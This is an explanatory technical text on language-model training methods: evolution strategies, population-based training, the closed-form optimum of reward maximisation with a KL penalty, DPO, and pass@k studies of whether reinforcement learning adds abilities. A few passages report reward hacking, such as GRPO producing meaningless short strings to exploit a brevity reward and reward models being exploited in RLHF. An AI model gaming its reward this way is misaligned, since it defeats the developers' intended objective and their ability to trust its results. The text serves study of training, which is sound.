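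In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, altering every parameter. Many researchers had assumed that it could not handle so many. Each update used only 30 altered copies of the model, although earlier work had used over a thousand for much smaller networks. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so all the variation came from the parameters.

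Qiu and colleagues tested mainly on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The evolution strategy beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models. The smallest model solved 0.1 percent of puzzles before training, at most 0.5 percent after PPO or GRPO, and 14.4 percent after the evolution strategy. They suggest that changing the parameters directly can produce a better model even when the starting model's answers contain almost no successes to reinforce.

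The researchers also rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for short answers. With a weak KL penalty or none, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy did not, even without a penalty. The researchers suggest that when a model exploits the reward this way, models with similar weights rarely score well too. The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from only one task.

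EGGROLL, a method from Sarkar and colleagues, made large populations practical. Adding independent noise to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes about 16.8 million random numbers for each copy of the model. EGGROLL instead multiplies a random column by a random row, which takes 8,192. For large populations of models with billions of parameters, this made training about a hundred times as fast.

*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) calculates how much the shortcut reduces accuracy. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the shortcut raises the factor that determines the estimate's variance from mn + 1 to mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1), an increase of 0.1 percent in this example. It also introduces some bias, because products of random numbers do not follow a normal distribution.

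Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL, with populations of up to 1,048,576, to train a small language model from scratch using only eight-bit integers. The model predicted text better than a conventionally trained transformer, at 3.40 bits per byte compared with 3.58. EGGROLL was also competitive with GRPO for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran Qiu and colleagues' code on two small models and four tasks. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by about four percentage points or less. This reversal of Qiu and colleagues' result seems to come largely from better GRPO scores. For Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, the evolution strategy scored similarly in the two studies, at 16.8 and 15.2 percent, but GRPO reached at most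 14.5 percent in the earlier study and 37.6 percent in the later one. Abdi and colleagues suggest differences in GRPO code, settings or testing as possible causes.

Two later comparisons suggest that neither evolution strategies nor GRPO is better at everything. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension. After 300 updates on a single task, the evolution strategy beat GRPO on all four, by 1.5 to 5.2 points.

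Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared GRPO with an evolution strategy using equal computation. On average, GRPO did better with one attempt per question (pass@1), and the evolution strategy did better with 32 (pass@32). For example, a three-billion-parameter Llama model started with a pass@1 of 44.1 percent and a pass@32 of 78.6 percent. GRPO raised pass@1 to 47.1 but lowered pass@32 to 77.0, while the evolution strategy raised them to 45.9 and 80.4. However, the evolution strategy slightly lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's average pass@1, from 60.1 to 59.6 percent.

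Ba and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller populations. After 300 updates, a model with 0.5 billion parameters had an average training reward 0.035 lower with 16 copies than with 64, while the difference was only 0.003 for a model with 3 billion parameters.

### How far the weights move

Evolution strategies change a model's weights far more than GRPO does, even when the scores are similar. Hoy and colleagues trained their model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 updates each, and measured its distance from the starting weights. They explain the distance as a random walk. In directions that have no effect on reward, a copy's score is unrelated to its noise, so the weighted average of the noise is itself just noise. With normalised scores and the factor 1/w absorbed into the step size, the expected squared distance after T updates is:

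α²dT/n

They used a step size of 0.00075 and 30 copies. For a model with four billion parameters, the formula gives the predicted distances in this table:

| Updates | Predicted distance | Measured distance | GRPO after the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

The match is remarkably close, given that the formula includes nothing about the tasks. In a simplified model where reward is a linear function of the parameters, less than a hundred-millionth of each step's squared length lies along the gradient. The method still works because the useful parts of successive steps add up, while most of the rest has little effect on the task.

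This also explains why the two methods can reach similar scores with very different weights. They changed the weights in almost perpendicular directions, yet models between the two sets of final weights performed about as well as either. Hoy and colleagues conclude that both solutions lie in one broad region of good models.

The two models differed more outside the training tasks. After training on all four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3 percent with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, the score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. When Hoy and colleagues used 300 updates per task instead of 100, the model trained with the evolution strategy also lost much of its skill on the earlier tasks.

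Abdi and colleagues saw forgetting when they used evolution strategies to train a model on a single task, Countdown. The model nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates. As training continued, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell by roughly 10 percent from its peak, whereas accuracy stayed stable with GRPO. They attributed the forgetting to the size of the weight changes, which were about a thousand times as large as GRPO's.

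Ba and colleagues dispute this explanation. Their models' weights moved 41 to 44 times as far as with GRPO, but the models mostly kept their performance on other tasks. Accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable when they undid many of the smallest weight changes, which fits the view that most of the movement is irrelevant to the task. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on a small training set. This is plausible because both studies that found forgetting used only 200 examples per task, but nobody has yet separated the effect of the small dataset from that of the long random walk.

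### Training a population

Population-based training keeps ordinary gradient updates and adds a second process on top of them. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it at DeepMind to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control learning, such as the step size. One version works as follows:

1. Train each member of the population separately, with its own settings.
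2. At intervals, evaluate each member, for example by its average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. If a member is in the bottom 20 percent, replace its weights and settings with those of a random member of the top 20 percent.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and resume training.

Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the benefit of copying with a small example. The goal is to maximise 1.2 − (a² + b²), starting from a = b = 0.9. One member's updates shrink only a, and the other's shrink only b. Trained separately, each gets stuck at a score of 0.39. If the weaker member regularly copies the other's values of a and b and then continues with its own updates, the two kinds of update combine to shrink both numbers, and the score approaches 1.2.

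The experiments used populations of 30 to 80. On the three game benchmarks, the baseline was a random search over settings with the same number of members. In the other two comparisons, the baseline used carefully tuned settings.

| Task | Comparison | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 3D environments (human = 100) | 93 | 106 |
| Four Atari games (human = 100) | 147 | 181 |
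| Six StarCraft II exercises (human = 100) | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation (BLEU score) | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation (Inception score) | 6.45 | 6.89 |

Copying both weights and settings worked better than copying either alone. In DeepMind Lab, using the final settings from the beginning did not perform as well as the full method, so the order in which the settings changed also mattered. When one agent happened to discover something useful, its weights soon replaced those of less fortunate agents.

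Population-based training can be greedy, because it copies whichever member is currently ahead. Populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, which Jaderberg and colleagues attribute to this greediness. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the problem for the step size. Good hand-made schedules often keep the step size high for much of the run and lower it later, but a member that lowers it early may score better for a while and replace members that would eventually have overtaken it.

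### Leagues

In a league, the members of a population play against each other. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* discusses DeepMind's 30 agents that played a capture-the-flag video game. Each agent used reinforcement learning to maximise its own internal rewards for events during the game. Population-based training then used match results to replace weaker agents with altered copies of better ones and to adjust their internal rewards. Winning is the real goal but gives little information per game. Points within a game give more frequent feedback, though they can encourage bad strategies.

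A member's score in a league depends on the other members, much as a policy's score in self-play depends on its copy. Suppose ten members play rock-paper-scissors, and six always choose scissors, two rock and two paper. If every member plays every other once, a rock player averages 0.44 per game, a scissors player 0 and a paper player −0.44. If the program replaces the two paper players with copies of a rock player, a rock player's average rises to 0.67. If it then replaces the scissors players with rock as well, the average drops to 0. A paper player would now win every game, but the program has already deleted both of them. The same model's score can therefore change over time as rounds of copying change its opponents.

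### Where selection ends and steering begins

Selection can use data that depend on the learner. For example, a random search could draw a thousand sets of parameters from a fixed distribution that covers the whole space, run each model on the multiplication prompt and return the best one. The data depend on the model because each model generates the answers that determine its score. Random search still has all four of Demski's features of selection. It can draw any candidate, it scores each one directly, no score depends on earlier draws, and bad draws waste only computation.

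Random search would be hopeless for a language model because almost every random setting of the parameters produces gibberish. A plain genetic algorithm improves on it by reusing good candidates. *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) lists its main parts as a random starting population, the selection of parents by score, and reproduction, which can mean adding random changes to a parent or combining several parents. Unlike an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm can keep its best tested model unchanged, and unlike population-based training, it needs no gradient steps between rounds. Qiu and colleagues cite encouraging results for networks with up to about four million parameters, but also a later attempt to optimize 9.5 million parameters of a language model, which did worse than a standard gradient method.

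| | Genetic algorithm | Evolution strategies | Population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it try any candidate directly? | Only at the start; later candidates come from survivors | In practice, only copies near the centre | Only models that training can reach from existing members |
| Does each candidate get its own score? | Yes | Each copy does, but the new centre does not | Yes, at each evaluation |
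| Are scores independent of earlier candidates? | Yes, on a fixed task | Yes, on a fixed task | Yes, on a fixed task, but not in a league |
| Does only the final model matter? | No, survivors shape the next generation | No, each centre determines where the next copies lie | No, survivors determine where training resumes |

All three methods score complete models, but they differ from random search in where new candidates come from. An evolution strategy samples candidates around a single centre. If good models exist in two distant regions, it will usually move towards the one it starts near, unless its candidates are spread widely enough to reach the other.

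Population-based training can explore several regions at once, although repeated copying may eventually leave only descendants of one member. Between rounds of copying, each member learns by ordinary gradient updates. In the game experiments, a member took between one and ten million steps before its next comparison. During that time, it could reinforce only behaviour it had tried, so the next comparison could not select a behaviour that no member had tried.

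## The exact optimum of reward maximisation with a KL penalty

Where a training run ends can depend on its starting policy, its update rule and chance. For one common objective, however, a short formula gives the best possible policy before training begins. The objective is expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For a single prompt:

J_β(π) = E[r(y)] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

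β controls the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty became standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model scores the answers and the penalty keeps the policy near those that the reward model can score reliably.

### Deriving the target

Writing out the divergence turns the objective into a single sum over answers:

J_β(π) = Σ_y π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

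Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J_β(π) = −β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

This would be a KL divergence if the quantities in square brackets summed to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes:

J_β(π) = β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ π*)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising reward under the penalty is the same as minimising the second term's divergence from the fixed target π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy, and its score is β log Z.

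The formula has the same form as a natural policy gradient update, which multiplies each probability by exp(ηr(y)) and rescales. Starting from the reference and with no penalty, exact updates of this form reach π* when their step sizes add up to 1/β. With β = 0.1, that takes ten updates with η = 1. Further updates would move the policy past π*, towards the optima for smaller values of β.

### A rare behaviour that becomes the most likely

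Suppose the reference policy has three behaviours, and β is 0.1.

| | Common | Occasional | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Reward | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| exp(reward/β) | 1 | 148.4 | 22,026 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | 0.90 | 14.69 | 22.03 |
| Target probability | 0.024 | 0.391 | 0.586 |

The products add up to Z = 37.62, and dividing each by Z gives the last row. The rarest behaviour is now the most likely. The average reward rises from 0.05 to 0.78, and subtracting the penalty of 0.42 gives a score of 0.36. A policy that always chose the rarest behaviour would get the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.69, for a score of 0.31.

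The target is sensitive to β:

| β | Common | Occasional | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.153 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.399 | 0.535 | 0.066 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.391 | 0.586 |
| 0.05 | 0.000002 | 0.004 | 0.996 |

The formula and these numbers don't depend on how long the policy takes to reach the optimum. Learning the rare behaviour can be very slow, because at first it appears in only about one in a thousand on-policy samples.

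### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, the distribution before any evidence. The evidence is that the answer is good, and exp(r/β) measures how strongly that evidence favours each answer. The target is the posterior, the distribution after the evidence.

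One can sample from this posterior without training. In the example, one subtracts 1 from every reward, which leaves the target unchanged, then draws behaviours from the reference and keeps each with probability exp(r/β). This keeps every rare behaviour, one in 148 of the occasional ones and one in 22,026 of the common ones. The kept samples follow the target exactly, but they are only 0.17 percent of those drawn. This is selection in Demski's sense, with single answers as the candidates instead of whole policies.

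Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text. If the reward is for inoffensive writing, that policy might repeat a single inoffensive sentence. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this "distribution collapse", because the collapsed policy is the one that maximises the reward.

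Minimising a divergence, on the other hand, can work without reinforcement learning. Generative Distributional Control, a method from Khalifa and colleagues, minimises the KL divergence in the other direction, from the target to the policy. This objective is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, but it gives comparable results. Korbak and colleagues conclude that minimising the divergence, rather than maximising reward, explains why RLHF works.

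The argument is weaker for reasoning models. Developers often train them without the penalty and still get useful models, and concentrating on the best answers does little harm when a question has only one correct answer. Korbak and colleagues concede that there is a case for caring only about the best output in tasks such as translation, and that their account gives little help in choosing training settings. The two descriptions of the objective are mathematically equivalent, so the choice between them cannot change what a given training program does.

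In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) use the same result to treat fine-tuning with a KL penalty as something like a prompt. On this view, both condition the pretrained model's predictions. They are unsure whether this is the best way to think about RLHF.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) extends the idea by showing that supervised training can aim at the same target. The method samples answers from the reference once, weights each by exp(r/β), and trains on them. In experiments on Qwen3 models, this did about as well as standard methods. But weighting helps only with answers that are in the sample, and a thousand samples from the three-behaviour reference would miss the rare behaviour 37 percent of the time.

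*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) considers a model whose reward is its own log-probability for an answer. The target is then the reference probability raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. With β = 1, the three behaviours would go from 0.900, 0.099 and 0.001 to 0.988, 0.012 and about 0.000001. The target makes the model more confident in what it already does, without any outside judgement.

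### Training on fixed pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula into a training method. Solving it for the reward gives:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which no program can compute for a language model. But preference data compare two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of such comparisons, uses only the difference between their rewards:

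P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))

Both rewards contain the same β log Z, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, β log(π*/π_ref) is 0.637 for the rare behaviour and 0.137 for the occasional one. The difference is 0.5, which equals the difference between their rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the rare behaviour to the occasional one 62 percent of the time.

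Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) puts the policy in training in the place of π* and adjusts it until it predicts the recorded preferences. With y_w for the preferred answer in a pair and y_l for the other, the loss is:

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π_θ(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)))]

DPO averages its loss over a fixed dataset of preference pairs, so it needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers from the learner. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF with PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

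DPO can do without on-policy data because the reference, the rewards and β determine the target before any model generates an answer. Which model wrote the answers still matters when pairs are limited, though it would not with unlimited pairs covering every answer. If the reference policy in the example supplied both answers in each pair, only 0.2 percent of pairs would contain the rare behaviour, which has the largest share of the target but would have the least data. Training on fixed pairs can therefore produce a different model from training on fresh ones, even though the target is the same.

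### Limits set by the reference and the network

The target gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference, however high its reward. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states that the target concentrates on the best answers the reference supports as β approaches zero.

Language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, so the practical limit is how much the exponential can raise a tiny probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/β). With β = 0.1, an answer that starts at one in a billion stays below one in 45,000. With β = 0.001, the maximum factor has 435 digits, so in theory the limit hardly restricts the optimum.

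*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the reference is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the best policy under the penalty still makes mistakes. For the multiplication prompt, where the reference is right a quarter of the time, that policy is right 71 percent of the time with β = 0.5 and 99.99 percent with β = 0.1.

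The network may be unable to represent even a good target. The formula reweights complete answers, but a language model generates one token at a time, so to match the target, each token's probability must depend on how every possible continuation would score. Tomihari and Sato prove that, for their target, adjusting each token's probability separately cannot in general achieve this match without information about the continuations.

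When no available policy matches the target, the best one is the one with the smallest D_KL(π ‖ π*). This criterion can favour policies that ignore part of the target. Suppose the target assigns probability 0.49 to "good morning", 0.49 to "buenos días", and 0.01 to each of the two mixtures, such as "good días", but the available policies must choose the two words independently. A policy that picks English or Spanish with equal probability for each word produces mixtures half the time and has a divergence of 1.27. A policy that always produces "good morning" has a lower divergence, 0.71, even though it never produces "buenos días".

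This direction of the divergence is often called reverse KL, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that it is why methods such as GRPO tend to settle on one kind of solution. The opposite direction, forward KL, would favour the even mixture, but minimising it directly requires samples from the target.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace much of the problem to the target itself. Under the formula, the relative probability of two answers is:

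π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

When β is small, a slight difference in reward produces an enormous difference in probability. If two correct answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the reference for every β. A solution that was a hundred times rarer than another remains a hundred times rarer, so even a policy that matched this target perfectly would lack variety.

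GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of rare good answers just enough to cancel their low starting probability. With β = 0.1, the solution that is a hundred times rarer gets a bonus of 0.1 × log 100, or 0.46. In experiments with language models and a model that designs molecules, they found that this increased variety without reducing quality.

Reversing the KL penalty does not reliably help either, because it changes the target. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for a forward-KL penalty, which is:

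π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

λ is a number above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-behaviour example with β = 0.1, this gives probabilities of 0.090, 0.020 and 0.890. The forward penalty puts far more weight on a single behaviour here than the reverse penalty does, despite its reputation for preserving variety.

### Penalties that aim somewhere else

A training program may not optimise for π* even when its documentation gives the standard objective. Programs estimate the KL penalty from sampled answers, and differentiating an unbiased estimate can still give a biased gradient. The gradient has to include the parameters' effect on which answers the policy samples, as with performative risk.

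Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates of the KL divergence. With q = π_ref(y)/π(y), the simple estimate is −log q, and the less noisy one is q − 1 − log q. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward or add it to the loss. They trained two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, on mathematics problems, with fresh samples for every update.

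| Estimate | Place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log q | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| −log q | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| q − 1 − log q | Reward | Wrong | Collapsed |
| q − 1 − log q | Loss | Wrong | Stable |

The penalty in the second row has no effect on average and only adds noise. The last row is the version that GRPO made popular. For a single-token answer, its average gradient is that of the forward-KL penalty, so in the example it would move the probabilities towards 0.090, 0.020 and 0.890 instead of 0.024, 0.391 and 0.586. Shah and colleagues found that the correct version gave the best models on mathematics and on science questions outside the training set. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) also reports that several common implementations do not produce the intended gradient.

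### Resetting the reference

Some developers periodically replace the reference with the current policy. If each round of training reached its optimum, every round would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds, the result would be:

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β)

This is the target for a single round with a penalty of β/k. In the example, two rounds with β = 0.2 give probabilities of 0.024, 0.391 and 0.586, the same as one round with β = 0.1. With enough rounds, the penalty no longer restrains the policy. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the same accumulation in image generators.

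In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested resets on a summarisation task. Training with resets has the same exact optimum as training with a suitably smaller β, but the resets gave better summaries by the true measure of quality. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to resets leading to flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters affect the reward less and the reward model is more accurate. Since the two procedures have the same optimum but produced different models, at least one of them did not reach it.

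### Small penalties and none

RLHF still generally uses the KL penalty, but recipes for reasoning models, such as those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, often omit it. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo as earlier examples. A program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a reward model, so the main reason for staying near the reference model is weaker, and the penalty slows learning.

Others keep a very small penalty. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours with β = 0.0001. At that value, if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10,000. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on the exact optimum's accuracy, but NVIDIA reports that it kept training stable and kept the model's answers varied. As the policy moved away from the reference, the penalty began to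 dominate the updates and learning slowed, so NVIDIA reset the reference several times over a series of eight runs. One reset restored the model's coding performance after a sharp drop. Shah and colleagues likewise found that a penalty can stabilise training when the samples come from much older versions of the policy.

In theory, a tiny penalty still differs from no penalty. As β approaches zero, the target becomes the reference restricted to the best answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference reaches 408 by rounding three times as often as by splitting 24 into 20 and 4, so does the target. When β is exactly zero, every policy that always answers 408 is optimal, whichever methods it uses. The starting point, the update rule and chance then determine which one training produces.

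### When the environment is random

So far, we have assumed that the policy chooses every part of the answer. An agent that uses tools or deals with people chooses only its own actions, and the environment produces the rest of the trajectory. Reweighting whole trajectories by exp(R/β) then also changes the probabilities of the environment's responses, which no policy can do.

Suppose an agent can take a safe option with a reward of 0.5, or a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise no reward. The reference policy picks each option half the time, and β is 0.1. Winning gambles get such a high weight that 94 percent of the reweighted trajectories are gambles, and nearly all of those win. An agent that gambled that often would still win only one gamble in ten, and its average reward would be 0.13.

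Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains this as an assumption that the agent can influence its own luck. The remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and work backwards from the end of the episode. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, set up the problem with a reference policy, for which the values are:

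Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]  V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β)

Here s′ is the next state. The best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(Q(s, a)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The faulty version replaces the average E[V(s′)] with β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)]. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this gives too much weight to unlikely good outcomes. In the example, the gamble has a Q of 0.1 and the safe option has a Q of 0.5. The correct policy takes the safe option 98 percent of the time and earns 0.49 on average. A fixed optimum still exists, but one has to calculate it action by action.

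Reweighting whole trajectories makes sense when you can run the same task many times and keep only one result. An agent that has to act once in the real world cannot discard the attempts that turn out badly. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this reweighting to language models whose parameters cannot be changed. It runs several copies of an agent, uses a separate network to predict how each will score, and at intervals drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. As the number of copies grows, the surviving attempts approach the reweighted distribution, including the extra weight it gives to lucky outcomes. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, this method beat ordinary prompting and, with enough computation, GRPO.

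## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the starting model lacked

On-policy training reinforces answers the model has sampled, so the model's starting abilities may limit what training can produce. In the multiplication example, training can make 408 the usual answer because the model already gives it a quarter of the time. Researchers disagree about whether training can also teach a model to solve problems it never solved before. Part of the disagreement is about how many times a model has to fail before one concludes that it can't solve a problem.

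### Pass@k and the crossover

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. For example, 2 correct answers out of 128 give an estimated pass@64 of 75 percent.

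Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a model solves one problem on 20 percent of attempts and another on 1 percent, and training changes these rates to 90 percent and 0.1 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 10.5 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from 96 to 61 percent.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across many models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions trained by GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models did better when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics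 with images gave similar results.

They also followed a single run of Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

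The losses are small next to the gains in pass@1, and they don't appear with every algorithm. In a comparison of six algorithms, Reinforce++ finished with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on all three problem sets. The evidence that these runs added few new solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that reinforcement learning always removes old ones. Still, *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that more questions lost a verified success than gained one across its benchmarks.

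Lists of individual problems show a similar pattern. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the seven-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On one block of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had not solved.

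Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, had a different effect. Yue and colleagues found that a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tested. A teacher's solutions can contain reasoning that the student would almost never produce, so the student does not have to find it by sampling.

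Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, found 29 school-level word problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5 percent per attempt. Training had made the model more reliable on these problems, which it could already sometimes solve.

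Some of the early improvement in their experiments was in formatting rather than mathematics. For another small model, the share of answers in the required format rose from 9.2 to 53.3 percent, while the share that were also correct rose from 5.0 to 17.5 percent. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. When Du and colleagues continued training for 2,000 steps, this accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, so longer training did improve the model's mathematics.

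### Guessing and reliability

A large k also gives a model many chances to guess. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. The base model solved every question within 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among the 30 values would solve 99 percent within 128. Even on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing would solve 64 percent of problems within 1,024 attempts.

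Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Suppose one model solves each problem on half its attempts, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. At τ = 0.2, Cover@τ is 100 percent for the first model and 50 percent for the second. At τ = 0.8, it falls to zero for the first and stays at 50 percent for the second.

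Writing G(τ) for Cover@τ, they proved that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ

When k is 1, every value of τ has the same weight. When k is 256, values of τ below 0.01 have 92 percent of the weight, so pass@256 depends mostly on whether a model ever succeeds and very little on how often it does.

Training improved coverage at both thresholds on five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems. KL-Cov in the table is a method designed to keep a model's answers varied during training.

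| | Pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.3% | 14.9% | 1.1% |
| GRPO | 17.9% | 22.7% | 12.0% |
| KL-Cov | 28.3% | 33.6% | 23.3% |

Cover@τ removes most of the credit for lucky guesses, but it doesn't settle whether training adds abilities. If training raises the success rate on a problem from 5 to 30 percent, Cover@0.2 counts this as a gain, although the starting model could already solve the problem sometimes.

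Guessing is also unlikely to explain all of the base models' successes. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming, where a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest word problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

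### From no successes to nearly all

The clearest evidence for a larger gain comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adapted Manufactoria, a browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so a language model could not have seen the solutions before. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

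Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter model, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress because a group of answers that all fail gives no training signal. The researchers then split training into two stages.

In the first stage, the reward was the fraction of tests that a program passed. If four programs pass 3, 5, 5 and 7 of ten tests, the all-or-nothing rule gives them all a reward of 0, so their advantages are all zero. With partial credit, they earn 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7, so GRPO makes the last program more likely and the first less likely, even though neither solves the puzzle.

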